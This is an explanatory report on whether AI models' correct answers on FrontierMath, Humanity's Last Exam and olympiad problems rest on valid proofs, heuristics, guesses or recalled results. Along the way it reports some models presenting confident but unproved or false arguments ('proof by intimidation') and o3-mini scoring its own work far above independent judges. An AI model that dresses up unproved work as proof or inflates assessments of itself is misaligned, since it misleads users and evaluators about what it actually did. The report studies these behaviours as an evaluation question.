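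o4-mini solved five of the 23 questions, or about 22%, against an average of 19% for the teams. It solved around half of the eight questions that needed undergraduate-level background or less, which was also close to the teams' average, so its success did not depend entirely on obscure knowledge. However, it solved nothing that all the teams had missed, and the teams together solved about 35%. In a preliminary run, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five questions as o4-mini. This is consistent with models doing well on the more accessible problems, but with so few questions it could easily be a coincidence.

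These results count against the strongest reading of the graduate-student comparison, that the models could do little except repeat what they had read. They do not show that o4-mini proved anything, because extrapolating from small cases also takes little background knowledge. Epoch AI asks in its article whether the models are "simply guessing" and leaves the question for later work.

### Who could check the reviewers?

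Most people could not check the mathematicians' judgments of o3-mini against its solutions, because FrontierMath's problems are private and a full trace would reveal both the problem and much of its solution. Glazer acknowledged in March 2025 that this made the models' improvement harder for the public to assess. One of his workarounds was to publish comments from the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Outsiders can learn from these comments what experts thought, without the problems ending up in future models' training data, but they still can't check a particular verdict against the trace.

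Using problem authors as readers helps because they know the intended solution and can quickly spot a step that avoids the difficult part. But they may also be inclined to regard an unfamiliar route as a shortcut, or to read a sketchy argument generously because they can fill in the gaps themselves. A second reader from the same field, without the author's solution, would help separate these effects from the quality of the reasoning.

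The verdict on o3-mini began to go out of date within months. *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, reports that its October 2025 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think found better precision and use of knowledge, but still limited creativity and trouble with citations. By September 2026 the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *o3-mini (high)* lists a score of 140 for the model whose traces the mathematicians read.

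## What have problem authors said about later correct answers on FrontierMath?

Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated its review of o3-mini's raw traces with any later model. When a model solved a problem for the first time, Epoch AI often asked the problem's author for a comment and published a sentence or two. The table lists these comments by date. Most come from Epoch AI's articles. The first comes from Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, which describes the problem-writing meeting in Berkeley in May 2025. The last also draws on the problem author's analysis and posts. The labels in the fifth column are an interpretation, since the mathematicians did not use them.

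| Date | Model | Problem author | Comment | Label that fits | What the author had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o4-mini | Ken Ono, on a problem he posed at the meeting | He had never seen such reasoning in a model | Unclear | The reasoning on the screen and the answer |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Jonathan Novak | A standard argument, the same as his own | Probably recalled, rigor unknown | Probably the write-up |
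| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Dan Romik, on a test problem outside the benchmark | The model applied known techniques heuristically | Heuristic, with recalled techniques | The model's replies to him |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Author of a problem that no other model had solved | Epoch AI attached a comment but did not paraphrase it | None | Unknown |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Joel Hass | He proposed a harder version, which the model also solved | Unclear | Unknown |
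| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) and GPT-5.2 Pro | Ken Ono | Generally favourable, but the prose lacked some rigor | Rigorous or heuristic, depending on the gaps | At least the prose explanation |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Dan Romik | Impressed | Unclear | Unknown |
| January 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro | Jay Pantone, on two problems | Valid, with numerical shortcuts he had not intended | Rigorous or heuristic, depending on the shortcut | Unknown |
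| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | An author Epoch AI does not name | The author had not known of a 2011 preprint that the model apparently used | Recalled, rigor unknown | Unknown |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Bartosz Naskręcki | "Very nice, clean", with an answer from code and not from an analytic derivation | Rigorous or heuristic, depending on the program | Epoch AI's reports on eleven runs |

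For most of these comments, Epoch AI does not say what the problem author read. With Deep Think, Epoch AI's staff saved the full text of each reply from the Gemini app. The app hid the model's reasoning, so Novak almost certainly saw only the write-up.

Google commissioned and paid for the Deep Think evaluation used in this section, and xAI did the same for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. Epoch AI kept editorial control of both. Its articles on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 mention no commission, but OpenAI, which makes all three models, funded FrontierMath.

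### Early reactions to o4-mini and Grok 4

In Berkeley, 30 mathematicians spent two days writing problems that they could solve and o4-mini could not. An author earned $7,500 for each problem the model failed to solve. Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting and worked for Epoch AI as a freelance consultant, gave the model a problem that he considered suitable for a PhD. He watched its reasoning on the screen for about ten minutes. The model spent the first two minutes on the related literature, then worked on a simpler "toy" version, and then gave what Scientific American describes as a correct solution to the full problem. It wrote that no citation was necessary because it had computed the number itself.

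Ono said that this was how a scientist works. Researchers do often start with a toy version, but many heuristic solutions also begin that way, and it is unclear from his account whether the model proved that its findings carried over to the full problem. Yang Hui He, another mathematician who spoke to the magazine, thought that o4-mini did the work of a very good graduate student or better. Yet both men worried that people would trust its results too much. In He's view, the model had mastered "proof by intimidation", in which a confident tone replaces an argument.

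Ono's problem probably never entered FrontierMath, because the organisers wanted problems that o4-mini failed to solve. This selection also affects how to read the later comments. Before the benchmark appeared, authors had good reason to change or discard any Tier 4 problem with a shortcut that o4-mini could find, so the remaining shortcuts were likely to be less obvious.

The mathematicians who tested Grok 4 in 2025 were more critical. Epoch AI hired Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki to try the model on tasks of their own. Panova found that it did not seem to understand how much detail a proof needs, and that it was especially vague when a rigorous argument would consist mostly of words rather than equations. Naskręcki found its reasoning "full of gaps" even after he coaxed it into justifying a conclusion. He also warned that some of its false proofs were convincing enough to sidetrack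 a working mathematician.

Both were judging tasks they had set themselves, so their criticism doesn't apply directly to Grok 4's correct answers on FrontierMath. The model solved one Tier 4 problem, which another model had solved before, and over two runs on Tiers 1 to 3 it solved six problems that no model had solved in Epoch AI's earlier runs. The article includes no author's comment on any of them. Such comments might have been hard to write, judging by Grok 4's replies to the 2025 IMO problems. The evaluation site MathArena had the model write 32 replies to each problem and select the best one, and most of the rejected replies gave only a final answer, although the problems ask for proofs.

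### Deep Think and familiar methods

Novak's comment that Deep Think took the approach he had in mind makes an unintended shortcut unlikely, but it is weaker evidence of rigor. Someone who calculates a limit by the standard route can still leave out a necessary justification, such as the one for exchanging a limit with an infinite sum. Novak did not mention whether the model included every such justification. The origin of the argument is also uncertain, though an argument that handles a whole class of problems is likely to be in the literature. Google's earlier model Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved the problem, which Epoch AI did not notice at the time.

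Only one comment, from Romik's test, clearly supports the label "heuristic", and that word is Epoch AI's. Romik wrote in his summary that one of his problems had required "a highly nontrivial intuitive leap" and familiarity with advanced results. His description sounds more generous than Epoch AI's, but both may well refer to the same solution, since an intuitive leap is not a proof.

Romik also gave Deep Think a second problem, which in his view needed more original thinking, and the model failed to solve it. o3-mini had solved that problem earlier, which amazed him. That success counts against the June 2025 verdict that o3-mini lacked creativity, but it is only one case. Epoch AI also does not describe o3-mini's argument, so the model may have reached the answer by a less creative route than Romik expected.

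### What the authors' ratings add

Authors rated their problems in Tiers 1 to 3 for background, precision and creativity, and these ratings cover far more problems than the comments do. The ratings correlate weakly with Deep Think's success (−0.22 for background, −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity). Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in these tiers. If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, its success rate would be about 10 percentage points lower for each extra point for background and about 4 points lower for each extra point for creativity.

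Epoch AI reports p-values below 0.00001 for background and precision and 0.07 for creativity. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were really none. The standard test on 290 problems gives somewhat larger values, including 0.13 for creativity, but background and precision are still clearly significant. It is less certain that background matters more than creativity, because the rough 95% intervals for their correlations overlap (−0.33 to −0.11 for background and −0.20 to 0.03 for creativity).

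Epoch AI concludes that Deep Think improved mainly because it knew more mathematics and could apply it more precisely. It argues that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because someone who knows more of the existing work has less to invent. If so, creativity ratings would predict success poorly, as they did for Deep Think.

The negative correlation for background is compatible with heavy use of recall, although one might expect a model that depends on remembered results to do best where knowledge matters most. A problem with a high background rating may need an obscure result, or several results at once, and a model with wide but incomplete knowledge would do worst on those problems.

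It does not establish it, though, because authors may have understood "creativity" in different ways, and inconsistent ratings would also push the correlation towards zero. Epoch AI attributes the modest correlations to the difficulty of standardising such concepts. The ratings also describe what the author thought the problem required, and the model may have used a different approach. They can only help predict whether a model solves a problem, so a model that proved all its correct answers could produce the same three correlations as one that extrapolated them all from small cases.

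### Numerical shortcuts in GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that some model had solved before, and four that no model had solved. Epoch AI paraphrased comments from four problem authors.

After the model solved his problem, Hass, who works in low-dimensional topology and geometry, proposed a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. This is better evidence than praise, because a lucky guess or a trick that works for only one formulation would probably have failed the second time. But the model could have passed both tests by using a true formula it had never proved.

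Ono's complaint about the prose could apply whether the model proved the missing steps in its raw trace and left them out of the write-up, or never proved them at all. In the second case, the solution is heuristic. A write-up can also be more careful than the reasoning before it. According to Epoch AI, in some of Deep Think's attempts at an older IMO problem, the model seems to have accepted an argument in its hidden reasoning and found a gap in it only while writing it out.

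Pantone's comment is the hardest to classify. He works in analytic combinatorics, which uses calculus to solve counting problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each solved one of his two problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro then solved both. According to Epoch AI's summary, the solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. "Valid" suggests that he found nothing false in them, but it's unclear whether they were rigorous, because a numerical shortcut can be part of a proof or a substitute for one.

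The Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, … provide an example of a shortcut that is part of a proof. Each number is the sum of the two before it, and the nth equals

(φⁿ − ψⁿ)/√5, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 and ψ = (1 − √5)/2 ≈ −0.618.

The term ψⁿ/√5 is always smaller than 1/2 in absolute value, so the nth Fibonacci number is the whole number nearest to φⁿ/√5. For n = 10, a calculator gives 55.004, so the answer must be 55. The solver used a decimal approximation, but the error bound leaves only one possible answer.

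Now suppose the task is to find the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, where the denominators are the square numbers. A solver computes 1.644934, notices that π²/6 begins with the same digits, and submits π²/6. The answer is correct, but infinitely many other expressions begin with those digits, and the solver has not shown why the sum equals this one. Pantone's solutions could both resemble the same example, or one could resemble each.

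The second kind of shortcut fails when the pattern is false. This may have happened on the Tier 4 problem, which was still unsolved in January and whose author blamed an unproved assumption.

### An old preprint and a program in March 2026

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's early look at the solution suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. This is the clearest case of recall among the comments, and it was within the rules because Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath, since the problems are not public. Epoch AI doesn't report checking whether the preprint's result is correct or whether it applies to this problem, and an auditor would have to confirm both before calling the solution rigorous.

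GPT-5.4 (xhigh), the standard model at a very high effort setting, solved Naskręcki's problem in the same month, in one of ten additional runs on Tier 4. In July 2025 he had called AI "a very advanced calculator", according to Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, an opinion piece that reproduces his later posts. NDTV reports that on 5 March 2026 he wrote on X that the solution felt "almost human" and that the model understood his idea as well as the top experts in the field. In another post he called the solution good mathematics but said someone would still have to make it more readable.

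Naskręcki's written analysis is harder to interpret. He attributes the correct answer to code and "not analytic derivation", but also gives the run seven points out of seven, which means that the model fully discovered every step of his solution. One of those steps uses a symmetry to cancel much of the final calculation. None of the other ten runs fully found that step, and Naskręcki concludes that the model fails to discover this kind of argument independently, even though his score credits the successful run with finding it.

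Garry's List adds that the model used what Naskręcki called "one very nice summation trick" to extrapolate a path around the most advanced machinery. If the model proved that the trick works, its solution could be rigorous and shorter than his own 13-page one, but if it only extended a pattern without proof, the solution is heuristic. "Extrapolate" is the writer's word, so it isn't good evidence for either reading. It is also hard to see how a run that avoided part of the intended machinery could have discovered every intended step, unless the scoring used a loose standard for what counts as the same step.

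Naskręcki's analysis also has errors. It gives a mean score of 0.5 for the two runs that answered zero, but it lists their individual scores as 0.5 and 2.5, which average 1.5.

The failed runs show how hard the answer was to guess. In Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test no human could pass*, Naskręcki explains that the answer was meant to be a very large number so that a model could not find it by accident. In three runs the model estimated the number from small cases, and all three estimates were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. The successful program must have captured much more of the problem's structure than these estimates did, though a program can do this without a proof that it is correct.

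Naskręcki wrote that the model tried a slightly different tactic in each run and reached the critical conclusion only once, which to him showed that its reasoning was still fragile. He expected later models to succeed more consistently.

### Is an unintended shortcut a flaw or legitimate mathematics?

A problem's author usually wants to test a particular piece of work. If a model can skip that work, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model could have done it. FrontierMath's original limit on guessing reflects this concern, since it applies to a solver who has not done most of the mathematics. Epoch AI also says that a pitfall of short answers is that a model may get them right without the intended reasoning. On this view, the 2011 preprint exposed a flaw in the problem because it turned much of a research task into a literature search.

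The opposing view is that mathematicians themselves look up results, compute examples and prefer short arguments to long ones, and nobody marks them down for finding an easier proof. Naskręcki took this view of the model's solution to his own problem. Garry's List quotes him as saying, "This isn't a bad hack." Garry's List also argues that finding a paper the problem's author had missed is itself a capability, which seems correct for anyone who wants help with research.

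Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the quality of the problem with the quality of the solution. A theorem from an old preprint can defeat the purpose of a problem and still give a complete proof of the answer. If a model instead fits a formula to a few computed values, it has not proved the answer, even if the problem's author expected solvers to work that way. An audit of reasoning should therefore penalize unproved steps rather than methods the author did not foresee. A comment that mentions only an "unintended" shortcut does not identify unproved steps.

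How the author intended the problem to be solved matters more to someone who uses the score to predict research ability. A model that solves one problem by using a forgotten preprint may fail on another for which no such preprint exists. Hass's response offers a practical test, which is to change the problem so that the suspected shortcut no longer works and run the model again.

### No comments on the newest models

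Neither Epoch AI nor anyone else seems to have published a problem author's comments on a correct FrontierMath answer by GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The latest models with published author comments scored 38% on Tier 4, while GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the corrected version. The comments on earlier models cover fewer than half of the 20 Tier 4 problems that at least one model had solved by March 2026.

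Epoch AI has been able to publish much more about its separate set of open problems. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announces that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had given it, and directs readers to a full transcript of the chat. Any mathematician can read that solution and dispute others' verdicts on it, whereas for the private problems outsiders have only the problem authors' brief remarks.

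All of those remarks also predate Epoch AI's June 2026 revision, which corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The list of changes gives only the numbers, so some authors may have been commenting on problems that were faulty at the time. A model that matched a wrong reference answer probably did not guess it, but may have made the same mistake as the author. If both relied on the same plausible but false assumption, the grading program would have accepted the answer, and the author would have recognised the approach as intended.

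## Has anyone audited the reasoning behind correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam?

No published study seems to have had mathematicians read AI solutions to the exam's mathematics questions and classify the correct ones as rigorous, heuristic, guessed or recalled. Researchers have mostly checked the questions and reference answers instead. Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to examining the models' reasoning. One tests whether models can name the key idea behind a mathematics problem, and the other audits solutions to the exam's physics questions.

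### How the exam's makers vetted its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, first version) describes how the exam's questions were vetted. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models of the time. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be luck. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models.

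Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined each question and its worked solution, called the rationale, in two rounds. They did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can tell in that time whether a question is clear, but can seldom check a difficult proof.

Testing questions on models gives some protection against guessing. If an obvious pattern leads to the right answer, one of the models will probably find it, and the question is rejected. But the test only covers guesses that models made at the time, and it can let through questions with few plausible answers.

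*The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question of this kind. The task is to find the Galois group of the field formed by adding √2, √3 and √((2+√2)(3+√3)) to the rational numbers. This is the group of symmetries that rearrange the field's numbers but preserve addition and multiplication. The symmetries can change the signs of √2 and √3 independently, which gives four combinations, and the third root doubles the number of symmetries to eight. Only five groups have eight elements, and the cyclic one is ruled out because it doesn't allow two independent sign changes. A solver who gets this far and picks one of the other four at random will be right a quarter of the time.

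The answer is the quaternion group. A proof extends the sign change of √2, and then that of √3, to the whole field. Each extension must be applied four times to return every number to its starting place, and the order of the two extensions matters. No other group of eight elements contains two such symmetries. If five models had each picked one of the four candidates at random, there would have been a 24% chance that all five missed and the question went forward. If they had all picked the same wrong group, the question would always have gone forward.

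Phan and colleagues knew that a model could reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They encouraged contributors who saw this happen to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices. Some contributors must therefore have read models' reasoning before the exam came out, but they did so to improve the questions, and the exam's makers do not seem to have published a count of these cases.

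Faulty questions also pass the test on models easily, because almost any model will be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, even if it solves the question correctly.

### Audits of the questions and reference answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, used human review and AI analysis to check the exam's chemistry and biology reference answers against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% were incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues report an expert disagreement rate of about 18% from a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and 15.4% for the public exam as a whole.

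The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 public questions. Subject experts first judged each question, reference answer and rationale. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their final answers with the reference answer. Questions that failed this check went to two independent teams of experts for repair, and a third group made the final decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

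For mathematics, Zhai and colleagues give percentages only for the questions that failed the first check. More than 92% of these had a valid problem statement, but 36.8% had a wrong reference answer and 65.9% had an invalid rationale. If mathematics questions failed the first check at the same rate as the whole exam (73%), about 27% of all mathematics reference answers would be wrong, but the actual failure rate for mathematics could be quite different.

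One of the wrong answers was a formula for the dimension of a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. The formula looked plausible, but calculations for small n contradicted it. The correct dimension is n(n+1)/2.

The repaired version still has errors. Xing and colleagues drew 200 mathematics problems from the questions that Zhai and colleagues had passed or revised, and three experts with graduate training reviewed them. They dropped 18 as unsuitable and corrected the answers to 15 of the remaining 182. With these corrections, 11 more of the best model's answers were marked correct, and none went from correct to incorrect.

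All of this concerns text that people wrote for the exam. The defects that Zhai and colleagues list, including circular reasoning and overconfidence, are in the exam's own rationales, though the list could easily describe AI solutions too. The audit used the models' attempts only to check final answers, so it does not show how any model reached a correct one.

The errors still matter for auditing the models because here, as on FrontierMath, a model can get credit for matching a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on questions whose statement or answer later needed revision, and 52% after the revision. Some of the 14% may come from matching wrong answers, and some from questions where only the wording changed.

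### Can a model name the idea behind its answer?

Xing and colleagues studied a question close to the one an audit asks. For each of their 182 problems, they wrote down the key idea that explains why the problem can be solved, which they call a mathematical primitive. For the quaternion question, the key idea is that each sign change extends to the whole field, because it multiplies the number under the third root by a perfect square, and that the orders of the extensions and whether they commute then identify the group. They tested twelve models separately on solving each problem and on stating its key idea without solving it.

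The table gives the results for four of the models. The last column follows from the other two. A model that solved 96 problems but named the idea for only 45 must have solved at least 51 without naming the idea.

| Model | Correct answers (of 182) | Key idea named (of 182) | Fewest possible correct answers without the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 122 | 150 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 63 | 16 |
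| Qwen3.6-27B | 96 | 45 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70 | 24 | 46 |

More than half of Qwen3.6-27B's correct answers were thus to problems whose key idea it could not state in advance. When Xing and colleagues examined the reasoning behind such answers, the idea usually appeared after a first attempt without it, typically about a quarter of the way through. In most of the other cases, the idea was there from the start. It was rarely missing altogether, so it would be wrong to call these answers guesses. The model's accuracy fell from 53% to 41% when it was given its own advance statement of the idea as a hint, which also suggests that it finds better ideas while working than it can state beforehand.

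However, a solution can contain an idea without proving it. A model could recognise that the answer depends on whether the two extensions commute, and then assume without proof that they don't. Xing and colleagues did not score whether the argument in a correct solution was complete, so their figures do not distinguish rigorous solutions from heuristic ones.

GPT-5.4 judged whether each stated idea was right. Three annotators with graduate training in mathematics checked 200 of the ideas without knowing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 95.5% (a kappa of 0.91). GPT-5.4 had also drafted the reference statements that the experts then reviewed, which may favour OpenAI's models if they tend to phrase ideas similarly.

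### The physics audit

The closest thing to an audit of reasoning on the exam is *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 79 physics questions that had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question with a solution in numbered steps, 237 in all. The aim was to find the first false statement in each solution.

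Physicists read 174 of the write-ups. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, so GPT-5.5 helped judge some of its own work. The lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without seeing which side had proposed which label. In 79% of the cases that both sides covered, they agreed on whether the write-up contained an error.

Of the 154 write-ups with a correct answer, 130 contained no false step and 24 contained at least one. Eight of the errors were in abandoned attempts or were repaired later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two write-ups lacked a valid argument for their correct answer.

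In one of these two, the task was to count the eigenvalues of a certain kind below 14. The model used a faulty argument that the non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs, then counted one pair and the value zero to get three. The two eigenvalues it counted as a pair are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. Asking for the eigenvalues themselves would have exposed the mistake.

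Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements as errors and let omitted proofs and unsupported but plausible claims pass, so their 99% figure may overstate how many correct answers had sound reasoning. By their rule, a solution to the stack-sorting problem that read the formula off a table of five values would count as error-free, because every statement in it is true. An audit of mathematical reasoning needs to catch such solutions. The selection of questions also removed many of those most open to guessing or recall, and a numbered write-up may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

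Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether eight AI models could find errors in the same write-ups. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed write-ups a model flagged and the share of clean ones it passed. On write-ups with correct answers, the models averaged 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The best models did much better than average on the full set, but that set includes write-ups with wrong answers, which are easier to identify as flawed.

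The reference answer could also mislead the AI readers. When Yeadon and colleagues gave them flawed write-ups with wrong answers and told them those answers were certified correct, the share they flagged fell by 66 percentage points. This could also happen by accident, because 16 of the 99 physics questions the team examined closely had a faulty reference answer. Nobody has shown that mathematicians are as easily swayed, but it would be sensible for an auditor to judge the argument before looking at the reference answer.

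### Stated confidence

Models taking the exam also state how confident they are in each answer. Phan and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 were far too confident for their stated confidence to identify guesses, with calibration errors above 70%. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Zhai and colleagues report 45% for GPT-5.2 on the original exam and 36% on their revised version. On the revised questions alone, it fell from 63% to 28%, so much of the apparent overconfidence on those questions came from mistakes in the exam.

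We can infer little from a model's calibration about how it reached its correct answers. If a model states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 300 right, its calibration error is 60 percentage points, whether it proved those 300 answers or guessed them.

### Why recall is harder to rule out

Unlike most of FrontierMath, the exam's main questions are public, along with their answers and rationales, so a model trained after the exam's release may have seen a question with its answer. The exam's makers also keep a private set of questions. A much lower score on that set would suggest memorisation, but it would not show which answers the model had memorised.

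Models with web search can also find answers online. Phan and colleagues looked for questions that models could answer with search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. That check could not catch copies and discussions that appeared on the web later. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on the exam without web access and 38.6% with it. The gain may come from background knowledge, leaked answers, or both.

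Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by examining the search records of Tongyi Deep Research, an AI research agent, on 149 biology and chemistry questions. It answered 23 correctly without search and 37 with it. For 72 questions, the search results included web addresses that suggested benchmark data, but the agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for only three. Those three can explain only a small part of the 14-question gain, unless the automatic detector missed many others.

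The authors estimate that leaks raised the score by up to four percentage points. This seems to be the difference between the overall score of 24.8% and the score of 20.8% on questions with no sign of a leak. The estimate is rough because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The study includes no mathematics.

Search leaves a tool log that an auditor can inspect, but recall from training does not. The quaternion question is also a well-known textbook exercise, so a model could know the answer without having seen the exam. To test for a memorised answer, an auditor could drop the factor 3+√3 from the third root, which changes the group to C₄ × C₂, the product of cyclic groups with four and two elements. But a model that answered this version correctly might still have recalled its answer to the original question.

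## How often is a correct answer backed by a valid proof when the proof is graded?

Several studies of AI mathematics have marked the argument as well as the answer, mostly on problems unlike FrontierMath's. The figure an auditor wants from them is the validity rate, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose argument is also valid. As a conditional probability, it is

P(valid | correct) = (solutions with a correct answer and a valid argument) / (solutions with a correct answer)

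If a model attempts 100 problems and answers 40 correctly, and readers find a valid proof behind 30 of those answers, its validity rate is 30/40, or 75%. This rate measures how reliably a correct answer indicates a valid proof. It differs from the share of all the problems that the model proved, which is 30%. A stronger model can have a lower validity rate. For example, a second model that answers 60 correctly and proves 33 of them has more correct answers and more proofs, but its validity rate is 55%.

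### Olympiad problems, 2024 to 2026

Li, Luo and Pan (2024), in *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing*, gave o1-mini, a small version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, 60 IMO problems and 60 from the training camp of the Chinese national team. They described a seven-point contest scale with four points for careful reasoning, but o1-mini did not write rigorous proofs consistently, so they graded more loosely, for correct intuition and a correct result. The study therefore does not report how often a correct answer had a valid proof. On the problems with an answer to find, o1-mini was right on 19 of 37 from the IMO and 24 of 50 from the camp.

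The model's success depended heavily on the type of problem. It answered 35 of 50 problems that asked for all numbers or functions with some property, but only 8 of 37 that asked it to solve equations or optimise something. Trying small cases is often enough to find the answer to the first type. One problem asks for all positive integers a, b and c such that ab − c, bc − a and ca − b are powers of 2. The solutions are (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 3), (2, 6, 11) and (3, 5, 7), in any order. The model fixed a, set two of the expressions equal to powers of 2, solved for b and c, and tried various powers. It found every solution, but its search doesn't rule out others with larger numbers.

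Li and colleagues took the similar scores on the two sets as evidence against memorisation, since the camp's problems are harder to find online. This evidence is weak because the samples are small. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 points higher on the camp's problems to 25 points higher on the IMO's.

Mahdavi and colleagues published the first actual validity rates in April 2025, drawing on 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO. The last column of this table is inferred from their percentages.

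| Model | Correct final answers | Validity rate | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 0 of 12, from 19 problems |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% | 0 of 7, from 16 problems |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 1 of 8, from 26 problems |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 0 of 7, from 20 problems |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 2 of 14, from 29 problems |

The true counts could be multiples of the smallest ones that fit the percentages, but they are probably not much larger. For o3-mini, the evaluators marked 3.3% of all solutions correct, 4.4% partially correct and 92.2% incorrect. No whole numbers out of 455 give those percentages, but 3, 4 and 83 out of 90 do. The figures for o1 and DeepSeek R1 fit a little over 100 solutions each. If the smallest counts are right, the five models together had valid arguments for 3 of 48 correct answers, and one more valid proof would have doubled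 o1's rate. The difference between 12.5% and 14.3% is therefore not meaningful, but the finding that most of these correct answers lacked a valid proof is fairly secure.

In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Eleven models attempted each problem four times, and two judges independently graded every solution out of seven. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and o3-mini averaged 0.9. One of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks.

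Most of the six problems ask only for a proof, so these scores are not validity rates either. Problem 5 does have an answer, and it shows how little work an answer can take. It asks for which positive integers k the number

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is an integer exactly when k is even. This one case excludes every odd k and suggests the correct answer, "all even k". The hard part is to prove that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on the problem. A model called QwQ worked out that the even numbers satisfy the condition, then submitted only the number 2. An answer check would have failed it, and the judges gave it no points for the argument either.

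Scores depend heavily on the grader. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a verified solution and had it grade the same solutions, it gave its own work 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 in the original grading.

Models soon did much better. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) note in *IMProofBench* that the solve rate on those six problems rose from below 5% to more than 60% in a few months. By June 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed scores of 71.9% for GPT-5.5 and 88.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the advanced proof problems of IMO-Bench. These scores count all attempts, not just those with correct answers, as does the 43% of proofs that judges marked correct in the Open Proof Corpus. On problems that have an answer, the share of all attempts with valid proofs is still a lower bound on the validity rate, because a valid proof always comes with a correct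 answer. If a model fully proves 88% of such problems, at least 88% of its correct answers have valid proofs.

### What was missing from the snail solutions

Epoch AI ran Gemini 2.5 Deep Think ten times on the 2024 IMO problem about Turbo the snail. Turbo must cross a grid with one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and at most one in any column. The correct answer is that he needs three attempts to be sure of getting across. The model gave this answer in four of the ten trials, but none of those four solutions contained a valid proof.

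A valid proof has two parts. The easier one shows that two attempts may not be enough. On the first attempt, the first cell the snail enters in the second row may contain that row's monster. On the second attempt, the same may happen in the third row. The rules allow this because the snail enters the third row from a safe cell directly above, so the two monsters are in different columns.

The other part is a strategy that always works in three attempts. The snail first walks along the second row until it meets the monster, say in column c. Every other cell in column c must then be safe. If c is not at the edge of the board, the snail can enter the third row in column c − 1 or c + 1, step sideways into column c and go straight down. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of these routes is clear, and the snail has two attempts left to try them.

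If the second-row monster is at the edge, say in column 1, the snail needs a different strategy. It starts from column 2 of the second row and descends a staircase, alternating one cell right and one cell down. If it meets no monster, it gets across. If it meets one in row i, the rest of that row must be safe. On the last attempt, it follows the staircase to its first cell in row i − 1, steps down to a cell left of the monster, and walks left to column 1. The only monster in that column is above the snail, in the second row, so the snail can go straight down to the end.

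Deep Think's plan to go down two adjacent columns contains neither the detour nor the staircase.

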